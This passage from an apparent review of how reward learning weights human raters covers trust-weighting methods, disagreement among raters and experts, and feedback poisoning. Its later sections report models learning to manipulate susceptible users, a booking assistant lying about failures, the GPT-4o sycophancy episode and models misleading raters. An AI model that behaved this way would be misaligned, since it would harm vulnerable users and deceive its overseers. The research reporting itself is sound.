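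Because the confidence weight depends on trust, a learner that adjusted trust and its scores in a single calculation could reduce its measured error by shifting weight away from sources whose choices it predicted badly, even if its scores were wrong. TriTrust-PBRL prevents this by splitting each training step into two updates. One adjusts the scores while holding trust and the confidence weights fixed. The other adjusts trust while holding the scores fixed, and counts every comparison equally.

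Hosseini and colleagues tested these additions on a simulated walking task with two reliable sources, two random ones and one that preferred the worse behaviour. The full method earned a total reward of about 950. Without the confidence weights, it stalled at about 550 because the random sources affected the scores too much. A version based on Dawid and Skene's error rates reached about 850 and later fell to about 700.

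### Tests with known answers

The first tests of TriTrust-PBRL used artificial recordings and no robot. Each source judged 256 pairs from its own set. No two sources judged the same pair, so the learner could not take a majority vote. Reliable sources tended to prefer the better recording, adversarial ones tended to prefer the worse one, and noisy ones chose at random. A run succeeded if the correlation between the learned scores and the true ones was above 0.5. Passing that threshold shows that the learned scores tended to rise with the true ones, but not that they were precise.

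Hosseini and colleagues compared two starting points over 200 runs each. Every recording starts with a score of 0 in the stabilised version and a large random score in the other.

| Sources | Success with random start | Success with stabilised start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 noisy | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 62.5% | 0% |

With three reliable sources and one adversarial one, the stabilised version gave the reliable sources an average trust of about 0.84 and the adversary about −0.84. When a noisy source replaced the adversary, its trust ended up near 0. With three adversaries, the stabilised version never succeeded in this test and succeeded only once in another set of 200 runs.

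The learner also found the right direction in every run with a milder adversary. A source that only weakly favoured the worse recording got a less negative trust value. A source that acted as an adversary half the time and reliably otherwise ended up with a value near 0, and one that acted as an adversary a quarter of the time kept a slightly positive value. The learner can therefore learn from a consistent adversary but can only discount an occasional one, because a single trust value cannot indicate which of the source's choices to reverse.

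A larger test covered all 66 ways of dividing ten sources into reliable, noisy and adversarial ones, with 100 runs for each. In the 30 mixtures where reliable sources outnumbered adversarial ones, the stabilised version succeeded about 99 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 57 per cent from a random start. Its success was close to chance when the two were equal in number, and it usually learned the reverse of the true reward when adversarial sources outnumbered reliable ones. Noisy sources made little difference except near a tie. The method therefore needs a "reliable majority" only in the sense that reliable sources must outnumber adversarial ones, and they can still be a minority of the whole group.

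### Two explanations of the same choices

The failure with three adversaries has nothing to do with too little data or poor training. Suppose source A usually prefers recording x, while B, C and D usually prefer y. The trust-scaled formula can explain this in two ways:

| | A is reliable | B, C and D are reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Score of x minus score of y | 1 | −1 |
| Trust in A | 1 | −1 |
| Trust in B, C and D | −1 | 1 |
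| Probability that A picks x | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Probability that B, C or D picks x | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The columns differ only by the reversal of signs mentioned in the case for reliability, so both would fit any further comparisons from the same sources equally well. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, if the sources' comparisons overlap enough, the choices determine everything except this reversal and a constant added to every score. The constant is harmless, but a robot trained on the reversed scores would try to do the opposite of what its designers wanted.

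The same ambiguity arises when people rank a fixed list of items. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the items' scores and the workers' reliability together, and allows for adversarial workers. A person reading the list may notice if it is upside down, but a robot acts on its scores and then collects more feedback about the resulting behaviour.

The starting point determines which explanation TriTrust-PBRL reaches. In the stabilised version, all scores begin at 0 and all sources have the same normalised trust, so the first update works like an equal vote and follows the majority. The learner then compares each source with the resulting scores, which raises its trust in the majority and lowers its trust in the minority. A large random start gives the scores an arbitrary direction before any feedback arrives, and the learner comes to trust whichever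 sources happen to agree with it. The 62.5 per cent in the earlier table therefore reflects the majority's weaker influence, which helps when the majority is wrong, rather than an ability to detect adversaries.

If designers can't count on most raters being reliable, they need information from outside the comparisons. The program in Yamagata and colleagues' experiments could use its Pac-Man score to recognise a bad trainer even if all the others were bad too. *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise*, a 2025 paper by Czempin and colleagues, describes a method that fits a neural reward model together with each rater's expertise, which can vary with the situation. The method uses a small trusted set of comparisons to choose which version of the model to keep. It also assumes that expertise is never negative, which is enough on its own to exclude the reversed explanation,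 but means the learner can only ignore a saboteur and can't learn from her wrong answers.

In principle, the designers need very little outside information. If they know that source A is better than chance, they can require A's trust to be positive, which rules out the right-hand column of the table. They don't need to know anything about B, C or D.

### Results in robot control

The robot experiments added TriTrust-PBRL to PEBBLE, an existing system that learns from comparisons and weights all sources equally. Both the robots and the sources were simulated. In the main tests, three of the four sources were reliable and the fourth was either adversarial or noisy, so the condition for finding the right direction always held. Each result averages ten runs.

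The adversary did the most harm in a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. PEBBLE's success rate stayed near zero, while TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85 per cent of the time and a learner that received the true reward about 100 per cent. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL earned a total reward of about 800, and the methods without source weights earned at most 570.

Two of those methods, RIME and MCP, are designed to limit the harm from individual bad comparisons without tracking who made them. On the sweeping task, RIME reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate, and MCP did no better than PEBBLE. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that neither was built for a source that is consistently wrong, so the comparison with PEBBLE is better evidence about source weighting than about which method handles bad feedback best in general.

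TriTrust-PBRL's advantage shrank when the fourth source chose at random. All the methods learned the sweeping task, although TriTrust-PBRL still finished closest to the learner with the true reward. On the running task, it outperformed the other methods only in the second half of training. Random choices partly cancel out even if the learner gives them full weight, whereas an adversary's choices all push the scores in the wrong direction.

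In the walking task, an adversary could be more useful than a source that chose at random. With 500 comparisons from two reliable and three noisy sources, TriTrust-PBRL earned a total reward of 263. Replacing one of the noisy sources with an adversary raised this to 533. The same swap helped in three of the four pairs of mixtures that allowed the comparison, and the average gain across all four was 98. The benefit was gone by 3,000 comparisons. These averages come from only five runs per mixture, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but its direction is what the log-odds rule predicts.

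### Reliability and agreement among real raters

Huang and colleagues tested source weights on language models with Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). A pool of 227 people annotated their main dataset, MultiPref. RGPO first applies Dawid and Skene's method to the raters' votes, which can favor either response or call a tie. It defines a rater's reliability as the probability of giving the right verdict, averaged equally over the three possible verdicts, so random guessing would score about 0.33. The raters averaged 0.646, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Scores below 0.4 belonged mainly to people who had judged very few comparisons, so they may be poor measures of those people's ability.

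The reliability scores help to determine which answer probably deserved to win, and RGPO drops comparisons that were probably ties. Each remaining comparison then gets a weight in training:

weight = ½(tanh(1 − H) + 1)

H is the entropy of the vote, a measure of disagreement that is 0 when the raters are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly split. Each vote counts in proportion to the rater's reliability. If three raters with a reliability of 0.7 choose the first answer and one with a reliability of 0.5 chooses the second, the first answer gets 2.1/2.6, or 81 per cent, of the vote. H is then 0.71 and the weight is 0.64. The weight is 0.88 for a unanimous comparison and 0.5 for an evenly split one, so even the most disputed comparison counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

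Dropping probable ties is more drastic. A simple vote classed 12 per cent of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, while RGPO classed 29 per cent as ties. RGPO therefore trained on about 19 per cent fewer comparisons than the ordinary methods, which probably explains why each round of training took about 19 per cent less time.

Huang and colleagues added RGPO to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and to two related methods, SimPO and IPO. They used two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The main measures were AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which estimate how often a model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. With the MultiPref data, RGPO improved 16 of 18 scores, and 7 of those improvements were statistically significant.

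For Llama trained with DPO, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, rose from 35.6 to 38.3 per cent, and the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent. Qwen trained with SimPO gained the most, with its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rising from 73.1 to 80.1 per cent. Qwen's Arena-Hard scores fell slightly with DPO and IPO.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the step that estimates reliability. When Huang and colleagues removed only that step from the DPO version, the length-corrected win rate fell to 35.8 per cent, almost the same as for ordinary DPO. The rate was 37.5 per cent when they removed only the weighting by agreement. But the reliability step also determines which comparisons to drop as ties, so RGPO's advantage may come partly from avoiding hard cases.

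Huang and colleagues tried to rule this out by dropping judgements that raters had marked as unsure or as guesses. That raised the length-corrected win rate only to 36.1 per cent. However, it removed only about 4 per cent of individual judgements, while RGPO set aside 29 per cent of comparisons. A fairer test would drop as many comparisons as RGPO did, choosing those on which raters were most evenly split, without considering who the raters were.

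### Correcting labels one at a time

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, also tested source weights on MultiPref. Their method doesn't need several people to judge the same comparison, because it checks each verdict against the language model's own current preference. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice being the better one, and let η be the rater's estimated reliability. The probability that the rater was right is then:

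w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Suppose the model gives answer 2 a 0.2 probability of being the better answer, but a rater picks it. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.69, and training moves the model's probability from 0.2 towards 0.69. If her reliability is 0.6, w is 0.27, so her choice changes the model much less. At a reliability of 0.5, w equals p and the choice has no effect. A source-blind method would move the probability towards 1 whoever made the choice. RE-PO then updates the rater's reliability towards the average w of her recent choices.

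The formula has the same ambiguity as TriTrust-PBRL's. It would fit the choices equally well if p were replaced with 1 − p and η with 1 − η throughout, so that the model preferred the opposite answers and every good rater became a bad one. In practice the model's earlier training acts as the outside anchor, since Cao and colleagues start from models that already tend to prefer good answers. They warn that the method might treat the wrong labels as reliable if it started from a badly misaligned model.

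On MultiPref, RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama trained with DPO from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent, and that of Mistral-7B, another small open model, from 28.8 to 31.8 per cent. The gains were similar when Cao and colleagues used a different language model as the judge. Weighting sources cannot have caused their largest reported gain, 7 percentage points, because the data did not identify the raters and RE-PO treated all the labels as one person's.

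That gain also depended on the reliability initially assigned to every label. It was 7 points with a starting value of 0.9, but between 2 and 3 points with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99. Cao and colleagues chose their settings by performance on the same benchmarks they used to report results, which may make the method look better than it would on a new test.

### How much of the gain depends on identity

RGPO and RE-PO also improved language models on data without real rater identities. Besides MultiPref, Huang and colleagues used HelpSteer2, which doesn't record who gave each rating. They treated all the first ratings in its lists as one person's, all the second ratings as another's, and so on. Ratings in the same position may come from many different people, although Huang and colleagues found consistent differences between positions in how high and how varied the ratings were.

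The table compares length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the same model, Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO:

| Test | Rater identities known? | DPO alone | With the added method | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, MultiPref | Yes | 35.6% | 38.3% | 2.8 |
| Huang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | No, positions only | 28.8% | 31.8% | 3.0 |
| Cao and colleagues, MultiPref | Yes | 36.7% | 41.1% | 4.4 |
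| Cao and colleagues, UltraFeedback | No, one imaginary rater | 40.8% | 44.1% | 3.3 |

The gains are about as large without identities as with them. Because the datasets differ, this doesn't prove that identity is useless, but it does make the MultiPref results weak evidence for source weighting itself. Much of the improvement could come from discounting doubtful labels, whoever gave them. Researchers could test this by rerunning each method on MultiPref after shuffling the rater codes, so that the labels and comparisons stay the same but each code covers a random mixture of people. Any gain that disappeared would have depended on knowing which rater gave which label.

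It is also unclear whether the methods measured the raters' reliability correctly. RE-PO's estimates for most of the 227 people in MultiPref were close to 1, whereas RGPO's estimates for the same pool averaged 0.646. The scales differ, because RGPO includes ties and compares raters with one another, while RE-PO compares them with the model. Neither team knew the raters' true accuracy. Cao and colleagues did check RE-PO with simulated raters, by taking another language model's labels as the truth and reversing a known share of them. The estimates closely followed the true reliabilities.

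The evidence that source weights help is much stronger for simulated faults than for real people. In the robot experiments, a quarter of the feedback came from a source that consistently favoured worse behaviour, which is close to the ideal case for signed trust. Ordinary raters probably differ less, and weighting helps little when sources are similar. The robot experiments also measured directly whether the robot swept the object into the hole, while the language models were scored by an automatic judge, whose scores may not match the preferences of the people who supplied the comparisons.

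A learner can also use differences between sources to decide whom to ask. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman et al., 2026) presents algorithms that choose when to ask for feedback and which teacher to ask. They outperformed simpler methods at recommending papers and choosing COVID-19 vaccine tests. Such a system may need information about how its teachers differ even if it weights their answers equally.

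### Sources without relationships

None of these experiments tests whether a relationship with a source, or admiration for it, should matter apart from the source's accuracy. The learner identifies each source only by a code attached to its feedback. MultiPref includes both ordinary annotators and subject experts, but RGPO ignores this distinction and estimates every annotator's reliability from their votes.

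The experiments do bear on one part of Minsky's proposal, because the learned reward defines the robot's goal and more trusted sources have more influence on that reward. TriTrust-PBRL gives more trust to sources that agree with the scores from an initial vote in which all sources counted equally, whereas Minsky's child would give more influence to her mother because of their bond, however many strangers disagreed.

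The mixture of one reliable source and three adversaries would be a good test for comparing these rules. Researchers could name one source as the caregiver and fix its trust at 1, while the learner estimated how far to trust the others. If the caregiver were the reliable source, the learner should find the right reward, which the stabilised method almost always failed to do. If the caregiver were an adversary among three reliable sources, the same rule could push the learner towards the wrong reward, in a mixture where the stabilised method always succeeded. To test Byrnes's proposal, researchers would need a learner that found one source's approval more rewarding than another's even though both were equally accurate. They could then see whether the extra reward helped it to learn what that source wanted or made it more inclined to deceive that source.

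## Who gets trusted, and what can go wrong

With real people, a learner usually has to infer reliability from agreement, but somebody can disagree with the majority without being wrong.

### When a minority view looks like error

Suppose 100 raters judge whether answers are acceptable. They all hold the same view on 60 per cent of the answers. On the other 40 per cent, 70 hold one view and 30 hold the opposite. They are equally careful, each reporting their own view 95 per cent of the time.

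If developers score these raters against the majority's view, the 70 get 95 per cent. The other 30 match the majority on 95 per cent of the agreed items, but on the contested items they match it only when they slip, which is 5 per cent of the time. Their score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. The log-odds rule then gives these weights:

| | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters | 70% | 30% |
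| Apparent accuracy | 95% | 59% |
| Weight of each rater | 2.94 | 0.36 |
| Share of total weight | 95% | 5% |

Each minority rater now counts about an eighth as much as a majority rater.

The minority would lose a vote of all 100 raters even with equal weights, but developers usually collect only a few verdicts on each item. If five equally weighted raters judge each item and nobody slips, the minority wins on about 16 per cent of contested items. With the weights in the table, a single majority rater outweighs four minority raters, so the minority wins only when all five raters belong to it, which happens on about 0.2 per cent of contested items. The weights also make the reward model favour the majority more strongly. On contested items, the standard formula gives the majority's answer a lead of about 0.75 when fitted to everybody's choices equally, and about 2.25 when fitted with the weights.

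Longer records don't help, because they only measure the 59 per cent more precisely. Keeping separate records for each subject makes the problem worse. If the contested items all belong to one subject, the minority looks 5 per cent accurate on it, so its weight there becomes −2.94, or 0 if the learner doesn't allow negative weights.

### Telling a different view from a careless one

A careless rater could also match the majority on 59 per cent of items, but two careless raters would agree with each other less often than two raters from the minority group. The minority raters agree on about 90 per cent of items because they share the same views. Two careless raters who each score 59 per cent agree on only about 52 per cent if their errors are independent.

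*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a method that uses this. It assumes that each item has one correct label for each group of raters. A rater gives their group's label with some probability, which measures competence, and otherwise answers out of habit. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it estimates the labels and the raters' competence together, but it compares raters with their own group instead of with everybody.

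Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters, split 80 to 20 into a majority and a minority, with five verdicts on each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed more often, the standard methods got more of the minority's labels wrong but stayed accurate for the majority's. The new method recovered most of the labels for both groups. Its estimates of competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method called MACE.

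The method requires data on which group each rater belongs to, and enough raters in each group. When the minority made up 30 per cent of the raters, five verdicts per item were enough for 92 per cent accuracy on the minority's labels. At 10 per cent, the method needed more than 15. On real data, models trained on the method's labels predicted groups' ratings of politeness better than other models did, but they were not significantly better at predicting ratings of offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think that people's views on offensiveness in that dataset didn't follow the study's demographic groups.

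The reasons people give can also help rule out error as the cause of a disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined social media posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive. Raters had highlighted the words that led them to their label. In 73.1 per cent of the pairs who chose different labels, the words both people highlighted made up at least 30 per cent of all the words highlighted by either, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. These raters had apparently noticed the same thing but drawn the line in different places. The three models still gave the majority's label on about 70 per cent of disputed posts.

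One label from each person can't show whether they would give the same answer again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that people often answer without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot, and that this is common for judgements about values. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters shifted its average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Developers could therefore ask some questions twice. A minority rater from the example would repeat an answer about 90 per cent of the time, while somebody guessing between two options would do so half the time. This check removes guesses without penalising unpopular views, but it can't detect someone who is consistently mistaken.

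### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Developers can't avoid these disagreements just by hiring experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models had given to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales and discussing practice cases. Each then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm, without knowing which model had written it.

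The raters still agreed poorly. The main measure was the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. Values below 0.40 count as poor, and those for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. A second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was −0.203 for "boundaries" (how clearly an answer stated the AI's limits), which means the raters agreed less on that factor than they would have by chance.

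One psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of the answers a 2 for boundaries, because she or he reserved high marks for answers that explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 answers that the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2. Averaging the two scores gives those 163 answers a 3, which reflects neither standard.

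In interviews, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the person would seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. They disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about answers about ADHD.

These figures may exaggerate the problem for RLHF, which usually relies on comparisons between answers. The two measures count it as disagreement when one psychiatrist scores more strictly than another, even though both may prefer the same answer. But a psychiatrist who insists on an explicit reminder may also choose differently when only one of two answers contains it. The psychiatrists rated each answer only once, so there is no way to tell how consistently each would have scored the same answer again.

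If a learner estimated these experts' reliability from their agreement, it would give the most weight to whichever two happened to agree most, and adding a fourth psychiatrist could change the result. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because somebody would have to give up a defensible position. They suggest that experts declare their clinical approach before they start rating, so that developers can store the ratings by approach. The developers of a crisis line could then give more weight to the approach that suits it. This is harder for the developers of a general chatbot, because they can't tell whether the next user will be curious or in danger.

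### Keeping more than one standard

Developers can train several reward models instead of merging everybody's views into one. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) do this in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, giving each model a share so that the models split over any two answers in the same proportions as the raters. In the example, ignoring slips, one model with a 70 per cent share and another with 30 per cent would be enough.

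Error here is the squared gap between the two splits. A single reward model that always favors the majority has an error of 0.3² = 0.09 on the contested items, while the pair has none. In tests on four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to beat the lowest error possible for any single model that always favors one side.

This approach doesn't require raters' identities, which protects their privacy. But if 30 per cent of raters dissent on each of two questions, developers can't tell from the splits whether they are the same people. The reward models also reproduce careless votes as accurately as considered ones, so developers may still need to check raters for consistency first.

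Developers can use each reward model to train a separate version of the language model. They could then show users several answers, let users choose a version, or pick a version at random, weighted by the shares. A random choice might suit story-writing, but someone in a crisis could get a different clinical approach each time. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly sensitive issues.

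Liu and colleagues describe personalised reward models that score an answer using facts about the person as well as the answer itself. The 30 minority raters could then have a model that suits them without changing anybody else's. But people may hear only what they already believe, and a learner may treat a factual mistake as a preference. For example, a model shouldn't adapt to a user's mistaken belief about the safe dose of a medicine.

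Coyne therefore recommends deciding whose judgement should govern each kind of question, and collecting and combining feedback separately for each. The first two columns below follow Coyne's examples, and the third shows what each choice would mean for source weights:

| Question | Whose judgement counts | What could justify a higher weight |
|---|---|---|
| Is this advice about a medicine dose correct? | People who know the facts | Accuracy |
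| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a song? | The community | Representing or correctly reporting its views |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? | A representative group of the public | Fair representation, not agreement |
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | The developers | Agreement with the developers |

This choice matters because developers often select raters by agreement. For its InstructGPT models, OpenAI tended to reject raters who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. If the researchers in the example shared the majority's views, the 30 minority raters would usually fail that test. The test makes sense if raters stand in for the developers, but Coyne considers it self-defeating if they are supposed to represent the public. A method called jury learning makes the choice explicit by modelling each rater separately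 and then having developers specify which people or groups should decide, and in what proportions.

Separate feedback for each question still has to influence a single language model, so somebody must decide how much accuracy matters relative to tone or offensiveness. Coyne points out that someone must also settle whose judgement governs that decision.

### When the model can tell who is judging

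Identity can enter training in two places. The training rule may use it to weight feedback, and the model itself may see it before it answers:

| | Model can't see who will judge | Model can see who will judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training rule ignores identity | Ordinary RLHF with paid raters | Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down |
| Training rule uses identity | Reliability weights, as in RGPO | Personalised reward models |

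In the right-hand column, the model can learn to behave differently for different judges, even if the training rule treats everybody's feedback alike.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Most users approved of sound advice, but a minority approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior. Each conversation included a short description of the user's character, such as independent or easily convinced.

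Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving everybody else appropriate advice. It could identify them from descriptions that called them gullible, but also from other differences between the users' descriptions.

Even so small a group can affect what a model learns. Suppose every user gives 1 for the kind of answer they like and −1 for the other kind. A model that can't tell users apart earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 by always giving sound advice and −0.96 by always encouraging harm, so it learns to give sound advice. A model that can tell them apart earns 1 by giving each group the answers it likes. This raises the average reward by only 0.04, but in each conversation with a susceptible user the reward rises from −1 to 1. Because these users are rare, the model learns to treat them differently more slowly, but it still eventually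 does so.

It also makes the result harder to detect. On standard tests of flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored the same as before training. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to help, even when they made up 75 per cent of it. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a separate setting, a booking assistant had learned to lie when its booking tool failed. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead discouraged users from booking at all.

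The experiments used simulated users and models with at most 27 billion parameters, so they show that targeting can arise but not how common it is among real users. Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually can't tell them apart. This protection weakens when raters chat with the model, since what they write may reveal who they are.

Developers who want source weights can therefore keep the rater codes in the training software and out of anything the model reads. This is harder with ordinary users, because the model reads their messages and saved history as part of the conversation. Giving no weight to feedback from susceptible users would remove the incentive to exploit them, but developers would first have to identify these users, and would then ignore their legitimate complaints too.

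### User votes and the GPT-4o update

A 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, shows the risks of taking feedback from anyone who uses a product. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can favour answers that agree with the user.

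The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only part of the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This is the company's early assessment, not a controlled experiment, so we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed.

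The company didn't publish the weights of its reward signals, but a made-up example shows how a modest change in them could change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings put the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the user ratings have 20 per cent of the weight, the candid answer's total is higher by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. At 40 per cent, it is lower by 0.2. More votes wouldn't correct this, because the users share the error.

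Before the release, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, which it calls "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

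In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, let users choose among several default personalities, and explore more democratic ways to gather feedback. In the longer account, OpenAI added that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when the measured results looked good. It also promised tests for flattery, more attention to expert testers, and in some cases an extra trial with volunteers.

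Selected raters might have prevented this, because they could have judged answers by the company's written guidelines, which discourage flattery, instead of by whether they enjoyed them. They also tend to be less swayed by flattery when it is aimed at someone else. Giving enough weight to the expert testers' doubts would at least have delayed the release.

But those testers hadn't identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. A rater who sees one exchange also can't tell how weeks of agreement will affect someone. Paid raters can be fooled too. Williams and colleagues cite research in which RLHF led models to mislead outside raters about factual and coding questions. Developers who select raters would also face the psychiatrists' problem of deciding whose standard to use.

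The episode suggests different roles for the two groups. Users' complaints are a valuable warning, since they helped reveal within days what the tests and experts had missed, but maximising users' approval is riskier.

### Poisoned feedback and false identities

Some users may deliberately reward harmful behaviour, and if every account counts equally, one person with many accounts can have a large influence. Source weights limit the influence of unknown accounts, although methods that infer trust from votes alone still need reliable sources to outnumber adversarial ones. Weights also make trusted accounts more valuable to attackers, because anybody who takes over an account gains its influence. Under the log-odds rule, a source with 99 per cent accuracy counts as much as about eleven sources with 60 per cent accuracy.

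In the earlier group of one source with 90 per cent accuracy and two with 60 per cent, the best weights let the most accurate source decide every time. If somebody hijacks her account and always gives the wrong verdict, the group is always wrong. If the developers cap her weight so that the other two can outvote her, the group's normal accuracy falls from 90 to 79.2 per cent, but it is still right 36 per cent of the time during such a hijacking. Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how likely a hijacking is and how soon the developers would notice.

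Minsky's gate has the same weakness, because it protects Carol only if she can recognise her mother. A stranger who passed for her mother could change her goals, and so could an outsider who openly became an attachment figure, as cult leaders do.

Authentication can confirm who gave feedback, but not whether that person's judgement has changed since they earned their weight. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that raters who work for long periods under stressful or distressing conditions may gradually change their preferences. Their labels would then reflect their own state as well as the quality of the answers. This is still a hypothesis without results, but the paper proposes an audit based on five testable predictions, with thresholds for how large an effect would matter. Testing some of the predictions requires data that only companies have.

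Developers could check whether such changes occur by giving each rater some of the same items early and late in a period of work and comparing the answers. Comparing raters with one another may not reveal the changes, because people who do the same distressing work could change in the same direction.
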